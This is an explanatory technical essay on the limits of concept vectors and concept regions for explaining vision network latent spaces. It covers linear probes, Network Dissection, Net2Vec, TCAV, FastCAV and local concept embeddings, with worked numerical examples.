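# Limits of concept vectors and concept regions as explanations of neural network latent spaces

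## What concept-based explanations look for inside a network

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a neural network has learned in terms people already use, such as "car", "wheel", "striped" or "sunny". They run example images through a trained network and search the numbers it computes internally for a pattern that corresponds to the human term. Most of this work concerns computer vision. Much of the demand comes from automated driving and medical imaging, where engineers have to argue that a network handles pedestrians or tumours properly and cannot tell this by inspecting its millions of learned parameters.

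Saliency maps, an earlier kind of explanation, highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. A saliency map can show that an answer depended on the lower left corner, but not what the network detected there. Concept-based methods try to provide that information. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) compares concepts to an alphabet shared by the user and the model.

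### Layers, channels and activation pixels

A vision network is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. The layer's C channels, each H high and W wide, form its activation map, a block of C × H × W numbers.

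A toy layer with three channels on a two-by-two grid holds twelve numbers. If the three channels hold 0.9, 0.1 and 2.0 at the top-left position, the activation pixel at that position is the vector (0.9, 0.1, 2.0). The layer has four such pixels. Each is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per channel, and for the methods discussed here that space is the layer's latent space. The same construction applies to real layers, which often have hundreds of channels and therefore hundreds of dimensions.

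The activation grid is usually coarser than the image, so each activation pixel corresponds to a patch of the image. It also depends on some of the surrounding area, because deep filters work on the output of earlier filters. This rough alignment lets a method test whether there is a car at a particular location.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, the way a language model processes words. An image of H × W pixels with patches of P × P gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196. The base version of the model turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, and keeps that length through all its layers. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and which the final classifier uses to make its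 prediction. Each layer therefore outputs a list of 197 vectors.

To turn the list of tokens back into a spatial map, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) drops the class token and lays out the remaining tokens row by row from the top, 14 to a row. The result is a 768 × 14 × 14 block that a method can treat like a convolutional activation map.

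Tokens in a transformer are less tightly aligned with image locations than activations in a convolutional network. Every token can take in information from every other token at every layer, so a token may not keep representing the patch it started from. Lee and colleagues point out that nearly all methods for locating concepts within an image rely on this alignment. Some layers' outputs cannot be arranged into an image grid at all. The decoder of DETR, a transformer that detects objects, outputs one vector per learned "object query" instead of one per patch, so Mikriukov and colleagues had to leave it out of their analysis.

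### What counts as a concept

The more common definition of a concept requires only that people can describe it in natural language. Lee and colleagues quote a stricter one, under which a concept must be important for the model's decision. The stricter definition assumes that the network uses the concept, which a researcher would rather test, so "concept" here means any human-understandable attribute or object class. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define a concept mathematically as a function that assigns each input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

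Nobody can write down that function for "car", so the user supplies examples. The simplest kind is an image labeled as containing a car or not. A mask takes more work to make. *CoSy* (2024), a work on evaluating descriptions of neurons, defines it as a grid of the image's height and width with a 1 at every pixel that shows the concept and a 0 everywhere else. With either kind, the method's only information about the concept comes from the examples. If the annotators outlined the car together with its shadow, the method treats the shadow as part of the concept. A concept that nobody annotated cannot appear in the results, a limit that *Network Dissection* (2017), an early method of this kind, acknowledges for its own data set.

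Some methods build concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of scores ("has wings", "has a beak") and then computes its answer from those scores alone. The scores give the user a built-in explanation, but this approach requires control over training. Lee and colleagues also report the criticism that the scores come to carry other information. Post-hoc methods instead analyse the activations of a finished network without changing it. They are the only option for examining a model that somebody else trained.

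Methods also differ in who picks the concepts. In a supervised method, the user names a concept and supplies examples, and the method checks whether the network represents it. Unsupervised methods look for recurring patterns in the activations, for instance by clustering, and a person then has to work out what each pattern means. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes that patterns found this way may matter to the model without making sense to a human. With supervised methods, the user's concept may not match any distinction the network makes. Post-hoc concept segmentation, which this report examines most closely, is supervised. It uses masks for a concept to learn to predict, from a trained network's activations, which positions in an image show that concept.

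### Probes, linear separation and IoU

The usual tool is a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a probe as a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each channel value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy layer, a probe with weights (1, −1, 0.5) and a threshold of 1 gives the top-left activation pixel a score of 0.9 − 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.8, so it marks the pixel as car. A neighbour with values (0.2, 1.0, 0.4) scores −0.6 and is marked as background. The weights and threshold define a flat boundary through latent space, with "car" on one side and "background" on the other. Two sets of points are linearly separable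 if a flat boundary can put them entirely on opposite sides. Real activations seldom separate perfectly, so the probe is trained to minimize the number or severity of its errors.

The probe's weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary, points towards the concept side, and has one entry per channel in the layer. Two methods from 2018, Net2Vec and TCAV, made it standard to use this vector as the concept vector. For segmentation, the probe applies the same weights at every position, which makes it a single 1 × 1 convolution filter, as Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) observe in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. Other probes allow a curved boundary, and the concept then corresponds to a region of latent space.

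Researchers score a predicted mask by rescaling it to the size of the true mask and computing intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Here a car fills columns 1 to 3 of the two middle rows of a small grid, and the probe marks columns 2 to 4.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | neither | neither | neither | neither |
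| Row 2 | car only | both | both | probe only |
| Row 3 | car only | both | both | probe only |
| Row 4 | neither | neither | neither | neither |

Four cells lie in both masks and eight lie in at least one, so the IoU is 4/8 = 0.5, even though the probe's mask has the right shape and size and is off by only one column. Plain accuracy is 75%, because 12 of the 16 cells are correct. A probe that never marked anything would still get 10 of 16 cells right, but its IoU would be zero. Since most concepts cover a small part of most images, a probe could get high accuracy by marking nothing, which is a good reason to prefer IoU.

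The minimum IoU that counts as a match is a matter of convention. Network Dissection, which matches single channels to concepts, used a threshold of 0.04, which *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises as surprisingly low and unexplained. At 0.04, the two masks overlap on one in every 25 cells that either one covers.

### Three claims in one sentence

The statement that a network "has a direction for car" may combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that a layer contains information about cars, that the layer encodes this information as a direction, and that the network uses it.

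**The layer contains information about the concept.** A probe that works on new images supports this claim, but taken literally the claim is almost trivial. Schwalbe and colleagues observe that the input image already contains everything needed to find the car, since human annotators can find it, so a network that just copied its input would satisfy the claim too. The vision transformer described above has room for such a copy, because its 196 tokens of 768 numbers make 150,528, exactly as many numbers as a 224 × 224 colour image holds. The probe's simplicity makes the test informative. If a linear probe succeeds, the network has already done most of the processing needed to find cars, whereas a very flexible probe may have done that processing itself.

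Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. The difference between the probe's scores on the real and random labels shows how much of its success comes from the activations and how much from its own capacity to fit any labels. A low score on the real task proves less than a high one, because it may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe was too simple to extract it.

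Information about a concept might lie along one direction, fill a curved region or form several separate clusters, and a linear probe's success does not show which. Suppose a layer has two channels, with activation pixels around (3, 0) for near cars, (0, 3) for distant cars and (0, 0) for background. A linear probe with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5 separates every car from the background, even though the cars form two clusters and their average, (1.5, 1.5), is a point where no car lies. If the distant cars were instead around (−3, 0), no straight line could separate both kinds of car from the background. A linear probe would then miss part of the concept, even though the clusters would be clear in a plot.

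Showing that a network uses a concept requires changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. As Barez and colleagues point out, activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe will detect this information as readily as information the network does use. Even a high IoU score is therefore not evidence that the network uses the concept.

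"Fidelity" is the usual word for how well an explanation matches what it explains. It has three senses, which correspond to these claims. Fidelity to the label means that the vector or region predicts the annotators' masks on new images. Most papers report this kind of fidelity, which IoU measures.

Fidelity to the concept means that the vector or region tracks the concept itself rather than something that tends to appear alongside it. A claim about the shape of "fox" in latent space is worth little if the shape actually belongs to "grass". Wild animals in photographs mostly appear against vegetation and seldom on roads, so a probe can score well on typical images by relying on the vegetation. Schwalbe and colleagues stress the danger that nobody may notice how badly the probe does with an animal on a road, which is the case a driving system has to get right.

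An explanation is faithful to the network if it reflects what the network relies on to produce its output. This can conflict with fidelity to the concept. If a network uses grass as evidence for foxes, a vector that mixes fox and grass represents foxes poorly but may describe the network fairly well. A user checking whether the network has learned the concept of a fox would therefore prefer a different vector from a user trying to explain a particular failure.

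### The hypothesis

Mikriukov and colleagues accept that existing supervised post-hoc methods for concept segmentation work well for telling whether a network's latent space contains a concept, but they object to the methods' assumptions about the concept's shape in that space. They hypothesize that the latent spaces of typical vision networks are complex and "consistently break the simplifying assumptions" of these methods, which therefore miss valuable information about sub-concepts and concept confusion.

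Concept-based explanations rely on two assumptions. One is that a single vector can represent a concept. This fails if the network represents variants of the concept distinctly, such as near cars and distant cars, which together only roughly make up what people call "car". The other is that a concept occupies its own region of latent space, with a boundary that may curve. Such a region can include variants because it can bend or consist of several pieces. But if some trucks and some buses land in the same part of latent space, no boundary can separate the two concepts there. A method that reports two separate regions then hides the confusion that a safety engineer would most want to see.

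In the two-channel example, a linear probe can separate two clusters of cars from the background, so its success does not depend on cars forming one group. Treating the resulting vector as a description of how the network represents "car" does assume that they form one group. The hypothesis is therefore mainly about what a single vector or region leaves out, and only in some cases about how badly it segments. It does not cover whether the network uses the concept.

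To test whether each concept has its own region of the latent space, Mikriukov and colleagues fit a separate vector, called a local concept embedding, to each image and study how these vectors are distributed. If each concept did have its own region, the vectors for one concept would form a single group, and the groups for "bus" and "truck" would be separate.

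## Representing a concept by a single vector

Using one vector per concept grew out of the simpler idea that each concept might correspond to a single filter in the network. Researchers had found filters that responded to table lamps or bicycle wheels, although nobody had trained the networks to detect them. *Network Dissection* introduced a way to measure how closely filters match concepts. Net2Vec then replaced the single filter with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer, so that the weights form a vector for the concept. TCAV used a similar vector to measure how a concept affects the network's output.

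### Matching one filter to one concept

*Network Dissection* treats each filter as an already trained segmentation model and checks which concept it segments best. The concepts come from Broden, a data set that combines several older ones. It covers 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them with masks.

For filter k, the method picks a threshold Tₖ that the filter's activation aₖ exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images, so that P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005. It enlarges the filter's activation map to the size of the annotation and marks every pixel that reaches the threshold. The result is a mask Mₖ(x) for each image x, which the method compares with the true mask L꜀(x) of each concept c:

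IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The bars denote pixel counts. Both sums run over the images before the division, so each pair of filter and concept gets one score for the whole data set. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if their score is above 0.04. If a filter passes this threshold for several concepts, the method labels it with the highest-scoring one.

The matches between filters and concepts are loose. Examples on the *Network Dissection* project page include filters with an IoU of 0.293 for "train", 0.216 for "dog" and 0.142 for "house". The fixed threshold may partly explain these low scores. If a filter marks only 0.5% of positions and the concept fills 5% of them, the IoU would be about 0.1 even if every pixel the filter marked were correct.

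Choosing filter k is the same as choosing a concept vector with a 1 in entry k and a 0 everywhere else. To test whether these directions are special, the researchers took the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation to the layer's latent space. Each axis of the rotated space is a random mixture of the old filters. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Human concepts therefore line up with single filters far more often than with random directions. However, random directions are a weak baseline, and a direction fitted to the concept might still do much better than any one filter.

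### One weight per filter

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec*, made that comparison. They start from a counting argument: a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must share filters. Their method keeps the threshold Tₖ for each filter and learns a weight wₖ for each. At every position it computes

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

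Here Aₖ(x) is the activation map of filter k. The bracket equals 1 where the filter exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. The method includes a position in the mask if this value is above one half, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. Suppose there are three filters with weights (1.5, −2, 0.8). If only the first and third exceed their thresholds at a position, the sum is 2.3 and the value is about 0.91, so the position is in the mask. If only the first and second do, the sum is −0.5 and the position is excluded.

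Like other linear segmentation probes, this is a 1 × 1 convolution, but over activation pixels that the thresholds have already turned into zeros and ones. For segmentation there is also no constant term. (Net2Vec has a second version for deciding whether a concept occurs anywhere in an image. It averages each raw channel over all positions and does include a constant.)

Fong and Vedaldi train the weights on images that contain the concept, and they correct for its size. If the concept covers 5% of the pixels on average, the training objective weights each concept pixel by 0.95 and each background pixel by 0.05. Missing one concept pixel is therefore penalized as much as wrongly marking 19 background pixels, so the probe cannot do well by marking nothing. They call the objective a binary cross-entropy, although the printed formula lacks the logarithms that normally define one.

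### How many filters a concept needs

On AlexNet, the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter for 91.6% of the 682 concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. High percentages are expected because a single filter is a special case of a weight vector, so the learned weights should match it whenever training goes well. The failures are mostly due to poor training. Fong and Vedaldi traced them to concepts with few example images, often between 10 and 100, and to objects that fill less than 1% of the image.

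The size of the gains and the number of filters involved are better evidence. Combinations outperformed single filters by up to a factor of four for some colours, even though colours might seem the easiest concepts to assign to a single filter. When Fong and Vedaldi restricted the probe to the filters with the largest weights, average segmentation quality peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Quality for materials and parts dropped when more filters were added, which they attribute to less stable training with more weights to fit.

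On many individual images of dogs or trains, even the best single filter had an IoU of exactly zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. The score for the whole data set hides these failures because it pools sums across images, so images with large, strong responses make up for the others.

A single filter can also represent several concepts. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, around 15% of filters were each the best choice for segmenting at least 20 concepts. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because every concept must have a best filter and the first layer has on average 10.7 concepts per filter. But the distribution is very uneven, and many filters in the deeper layers were not the best for any concept. The torso filter is stronger evidence, because it responds to something real that no single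 label in the data set describes.

A weighted combination of filters describes most concepts better than a single filter does. However, Fong and Vedaldi compared it only with single filters, and they say its main limitation is that it is linear.

### TCAV: from a vector to an effect on the output

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for measuring how much a concept matters to a prediction, such as how much stripes matter to "zebra". The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish their activations at a chosen layer. The classifier's weights form the concept vector v.

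TCAV flattens the layer, so its vector has a separate weight for every channel at every position, whereas Net2Vec's has one weight per channel. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so a TCAV vector for that layer has 100,352 weights and a Net2Vec vector has 2,048. TCAV's vector applies to the whole image at once and cannot produce a mask, but the user only has to supply example images, not masks.

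TCAV then measures what happens to the output when the activations move slightly along v. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, and h(a) for the score that the rest of the network gives the class "zebra" when the layer holds activations a. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h measures how fast the zebra score changes with each activation, and its dot product with v, written S(x), is the rate of change along the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

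The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so it measures the fraction of images for which the concept raises the output, but not by how much. If four zebra images have sensitivities of 2.0, 0.5, 0.01 and −3.0, the score is 0.75, and it would still be 0.75 if the first two were also 0.01. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the magnitudes.

A linear classifier will produce some vector for any two sets of images, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. The test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" scored highly for zebras in one layer. Among the concepts that passed, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. The concept "arms" mattered for dumbbells, and 30 pictures per concept were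 enough to show this.

They also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on each concept could be measured separately. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word printed on them, and varied how often the word was wrong. A network that relies on the caption will do badly on images without one, so accuracy on such images shows how much it relies on the caption. TCAV scores for the image and caption concepts closely followed this measure. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge which concept was more important, they were right 52% of the time, close to chance.

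The experiment supports TCAV for concepts that are visually uniform and easy to tell apart, such as a printed word and a picture of a cab. Any defect in the vector also affects the score. If v represents only some variants of a concept, the score measures sensitivity to those variants but is reported as sensitivity to the whole concept.

### Why researchers prefer linear probes

Linear probes are easy to interpret. Net2Vec gives each filter one weight, and Fong and Vedaldi measure a filter's contribution to the concept by its share of the total absolute weight, |wₖ| / Σⱼ |wⱼ|. The weights also agree reasonably well with the older approach of interpreting filters individually. For about 80% of concepts, filters with larger positive weights tended to segment the concept better on their own from the third AlexNet layer on.

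Vectors from the same layer are also easy to compare using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The nearest neighbours of "dog" among Net2Vec's segmentation vectors were "cat" at 0.81 and "horse" at 0.73. Among its classification vectors, they were "muzzle" at 0.73 and "paw" at 0.65. Both lists make sense, but they differ even though the concept and layer are the same, so a vector's position depends on the task that produced it as well as on the network. Adding and subtracting vectors also gave some sensible results. The nearest concept to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", though with a cosine of only 0.17.

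The argument with the most theory behind it concerns what the probe can learn by itself. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. The last step of an ordinary classifier is linear, so the earlier layers have to produce something that a linear step can use. A linear probe measures how close a given layer is to doing this. On ResNet-50, the error of such probes on new images fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% near the end of the network. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one.

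Even a linear probe's accuracy can overstate what a network has learned. Alain and Bengio tried their probes on a small, untrained digit-recognition network, and its random layers alone cut the test error from 8% to 2%. A probe's success at one layer of a trained network is therefore partly due to the architecture.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes learn on their own. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They also trained probes on a control task, the original version of the one Barez and colleagues recommend. In this task, each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that was the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could predict the tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the accuracies on the two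 tasks selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Compared with the linear probe, the large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Its success is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. But the linear probe also memorised a lot, and cutting the nonlinear probe down to ten units recovered much of the selectivity. Selectivity depends on how much the probe can fit, and making the probe linear is one convenient way to limit that.

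Linear probes may miss useful information that a network encodes nonlinearly, though sometimes the loss seems small. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear probes with one-hidden-layer probes on models trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. The nonlinear probe scored slightly higher in some cases (0.969 against 0.961) and lower in others (0.525 against 0.560). These tasks are quite regular, so the result may not carry over to concepts such as cars in street scenes.

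These are good reasons to use a linear probe, but they aren't evidence that the network represents a concept by a single vector. They would hold just as well if the network stored "car" as five separate clusters.

### Cheaper vectors and vectors between two concepts

TCAV trains classifiers repeatedly, which becomes slow on large networks, some of which have over a million activations in a layer. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computes the vector without training a classifier. It averages the activations of the concept images, subtracts the average over all the images (concept and random), and scales the result to length 1. With equal numbers of concept and random images, this vector points from the random average to the concept average. *α-TCAV* (2026) calls the same difference of averages PatternCAV.

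FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than training a support vector machine, the linear classifier that TCAV users normally choose, and about equally accurate on most networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the two methods should find the same direction if both sets of activations form round Gaussian clouds and the latent space has many more dimensions than there are images. They call these assumptions strong and expect real activations to violate them often. Either vector also changes with the random images the user draws, though Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that doubling the number of random images roughly halves this variance.

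Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, finds the pairs of activations where two concepts come closest to each other. The method scales the difference within each pair to length 1, then fits one vector that points as nearly as possible in the same direction as all the differences. On a small digit-recognition network, a step along this vector almost always raised the output for the target digit more than a step along the TCAV-style vector. Walker's main experiments use handwritten digits, which a network separates easily. The search for pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of examples.

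Walker also states that using any concept vector assumes that the activations of different concepts are linearly separable, and that those of one concept are homogeneous enough for a single vector to capture most of its meaning. According to Walker, researchers examine homogeneity less often, and it can fail when, for example, the network has to distinguish a sub-concept. In the digit network, concept vectors generally had more influence on the output where the activations were more homogeneous.

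### Three points that no vector can separate

An invented example with two channels shows both assumptions failing. Near cars produce the activation pixel (2, 0), distant cars produce (0, 2), and a piece of background produces (1, 1). A linear rule gives each pixel the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and accepts it if the score is positive. To accept both cars, it needs

2w₁ + b > 0 and 2w₂ + b > 0

Averaging the two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. The left-hand side is the score of the background pixel, so any linear rule that accepts both cars also accepts the background. This happens because the background lies midway between the cars, and a linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the ends. A nonlinear rule such as "the two channels differ by more than 1" accepts both cars and rejects the background.

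What a fitted vector does with these points depends on the method:

- **FastCAV** finds no direction at all. The average of the two cars is (1, 1), the average of all three pixels is also (1, 1), and the difference is zero.
- **Logistic regression**, which fits probabilities, gives all three pixels the same score. With equal weight on each pixel, it assigns every one a probability of two thirds of being a car, and even a slight penalty on large weights shrinks the vector to zero.
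- **A probe that minimises the number of errors** gives up one kind of car if there is enough background. With three background pixels at (1, 1), accepting everything costs three errors and accepting nothing costs two. The vector (1, 0) with a threshold of 1.5 costs one, the missed distant car. The vector (0, 1) does equally well and misses the near car.
- **A concept boundary vector** has to match two differences that point in opposite directions, from the background to each car. Every direction fits them equally well.

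The error-minimising probe is the most misleading of these in practice. It returns a vector with the label "car" and an IoU of 0.5, but a reader can't tell from the vector that it covers only nearby cars.

Net2Vec can avoid this problem because it thresholds the activations, which is a nonlinear step, but the result depends on the thresholds. If both thresholds are 1.5, the cars become (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the background becomes (0, 0), so a linear rule can separate them. If both are 0.5, the background becomes (1, 1) and the problem returns.

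A similar failure of FastCAV occurs in real networks. At one layer of a vision transformer, Schmalwasser and colleagues found a concept that a support vector machine separated from random images with 95% accuracy, while FastCAV managed 55%, close to guessing. They suspect that the two averages were close together compared with the spread of the images around them. The two methods differed in accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was more often the better one.

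### Why more dimensions help less than they seem to

A linear rule is impossible only if the background pixel lies on the line between the two car pixels in every channel at once. This is much less likely in real layers, which have hundreds of channels or more. Suppose a third channel holds 0.1 for both kinds of car and 0 for the background, so that the pixels are (2, 0, 0.1), (0, 2, 0.1) and (1, 1, 0). The vector (0, 0, 1) with a threshold of 0.05 separates the cars from the background perfectly. A support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between the classes, finds this vector, and so does FastCAV.

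In a space of d dimensions, a linear classifier can separate up to d + 1 points under any assignment of two labels, provided the points are in general position. Schmalwasser and colleagues fit their vectors to 60 concept images and 60 random ones, in layers with as many as a million dimensions. A linear classifier could separate those 120 images perfectly even with shuffled labels, so only its accuracy on new images is informative. Segmentation probes are less able to fit arbitrary labels because each image supplies many activation pixels. For the vision transformer with 768 channels and 196 patches, four images give 784 pixels, more than the 769 for which separation is guaranteed.

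In a space with so many dimensions, many different vectors can also separate the same concept from random images. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, support vector machines trained against different random sets distinguished concept images from random ones with 98% accuracy on new images. Yet the average cosine between two vectors for the same concept was 0.19, an angle of about 79 degrees. Two unrelated directions in 100,352 dimensions would typically have a cosine much closer to zero, and some of the difference between the vectors comes from randomness in the training procedure. Still, nearly perpendicular vectors cannot all be the single direction of the concept, even if each one classifies images accurately.

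A vector that separates well may also describe the concept poorly. In the three-channel example, (0, 0, 1) classifies every pixel correctly but gives no weight to the two channels that distinguish near cars from distant ones. An activation pixel at (1, 1, 5) would get a much higher car score than any actual car, although it is far from both kinds. To test how much this kind of compromise lowers segmentation quality on real images, Mikriukov and colleagues compared global vectors with vectors fitted to single images. Even where the loss is small, a user who looks only at (0, 0, 1) cannot tell that the network represents two kinds of car.

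## Fitting one vector to each image

A local concept embedding (LoCE) has to fit only one image, so it avoids most of the compromises of a global vector. Mikriukov and colleagues obtain 500 vectors from 500 images of people.

Fitting vectors to small random subsets of the data would not replace fitting one to each image. Suppose that 10 of 100 car images show a rare variant. A random subset of 10 images has about a 6 in 100 trillion chance of being exactly those 10. Almost every subset mixes the rare variant with common ones, so the rare variant is lost in the average.

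### From an image and a mask to a vector

The procedure starts with a trained network, one of its layers, an image and a mask of the concept in that image.

1. Run the image through the network and record the layer's activation map, with C channels on an H × W grid.
2. Give each channel a weight, multiply the channel by it, and add up the results. This gives a single H × W grid of scores.
3. Rescale the scores and the mask to 100 × 100.
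4. Pass every score through the sigmoid σ, which turns it into a value between 0 and 1.
5. Compute a loss that measures how far these values are from the mask, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The last step repeats 50 times with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The learning rate is 0.1 and all weights start at zero. Written as a formula, the scores are

P(v; x) = p( Σₖ vₖ · aₖ(x) )

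where aₖ(x) is channel k's activation map for image x, vₖ is its weight and p is the rescaling. As in Net2Vec, the predicted mask contains the pixels with a positive score. For the base vision transformer, the LoCE is a list of 768 weights.

Running the same procedure on all images at once produces a global vector. Mikriukov and colleagues call this global version Net2Vec, although it uses raw activations instead of the thresholded ones in Fong and Vedaldi's original. Like the original, the procedure has no constant term, so the boundary between concept and background always passes through the origin of latent space.

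One mask covers every instance of the concept in the image. If a street scene contains a near car and a distant one, a single LoCE is fitted to both, so it can still be a compromise between variants.

### A loss with a missing minus sign

The loss, as printed, is

L = (1/hw) Σ [ α · σ(P) · c + (1 − α) · (1 − σ(P)) · (1 − c) ]

The sum runs over the h × w pixels, and c is 1 for concept pixels and 0 for the rest. The factor α is the share of the image that the concept does not cover. Net2Vec used a single α for the whole data set, based on the concept's average size, while the local version computes α for each image.

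Minimising this formula would produce the wrong mask. For example, if 5 of an image's 100 pixels show a car, α = 0.95. A perfect mask then has a loss of (5 × 0.95 + 95 × 0.05)/100 = 0.095, while a mask that marks all of the background and none of the car has a loss of 0. The formula measures agreement, so the optimiser should maximise it or minimise its negative.

The rest of the work suggests a misprint. Mikriukov and colleagues describe the loss as penalising low agreement, and most of their fitted masks overlap well with the true ones, which inverted masks could not do. *GCPV* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the method, minimised the average of |σ(P) − c|, which is correctly zero for a perfect mask. But that loss weighted all pixels equally, so marking nothing in the example would have given a loss of only 0.05 out of a possible 1. With the balanced loss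 and the corrected sign, marking nothing gives a loss exactly halfway between those of the best and worst masks.

Like Net2Vec's objective, this loss lacks the logarithms of cross-entropy, so the optimisation is not convex. The sigmoid is nearly flat for large positive or negative scores, so a car pixel with a score of −6, though badly misclassified, affects the weight updates only about a hundredth as much as one with a score of 0. With cross-entropy, a pixel's effect would increase as its score became more wrong.

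The starting weights therefore matter. If they are all zero, every pixel starts with a value of 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. The earlier version started all weights at one, so the first scores were the sums of the channels. In one layer of DETR, an object-detection transformer, 96.6% of fits had an IoU of zero when the weights started at one, compared with 1.2% when they started at zero.

### What happens when the vectors are averaged

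The average of all LoCEs of a concept is its global LoCE, or GloCE. Users can apply it to new images like any other concept vector. Mikriukov and colleagues do not expect a single LoCE to work on images other than its own, so new images require some form of averaging.

The earlier example with two channels shows how averaging can fail. Near cars are at (2, 0), distant cars at (0, 2) and background at (1, 1). Suppose one image contains a near car and background, and another contains a distant car and background. The vector (1, −2) separates the car from the background in the first image, and (−2, 1) does so in the second. Their average, (−0.5, −0.5), has a dot product of −1 with all three points, so it can't separate either car from the background.

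| Activation pixel | Score with (1, −2) | Score with (−2, 1) | Score with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near car (2, 0) | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| Distant car (0, 2) | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Background (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each local vector detects the car in its own image, but when equal numbers of images show near and distant cars, the average vector gives all three pixels the same negative score and detects neither car. If more than two thirds of the images show one kind of car, the average detects that kind and misses the other; otherwise, it misses both.

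No linear rule can solve this example, so the GloCE isn't the only cause of the failure. But averaging can also miss a solution that exists. If we add the third channel from before, which holds 0.1 for both kinds of car and 0 for background, the vector (0, 0, 1) detects every car. The local vectors (1, −2, 0) and (−2, 1, 0) still mark their own images correctly, but their average detects nothing. Fitting a vector to one image doesn't particularly favor the channel that all cars share, whereas training on all the images together does. When a GloCE performs badly, the concept may have no good single vector, or the averaging may have missed it.

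### Finding groups among the vectors

To find variants of a concept, Mikriukov and colleagues look for groups of similar LoCEs. Their main tool is hierarchical clustering with Ward's method. Every vector starts as its own cluster. At each step, the method merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters A and B, the added spread is

|A| · |B| / (|A| + |B|) × (distance between the two averages)²

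Merging the single vectors (1, −2) and (−2, 1), which have a squared distance of 18, would add 9 to the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster means. Merging (1, −2) with (1.5, −2) would add only 0.125, so that merger happens first. The procedure continues until one cluster contains every vector, and the record of mergers forms a tree.

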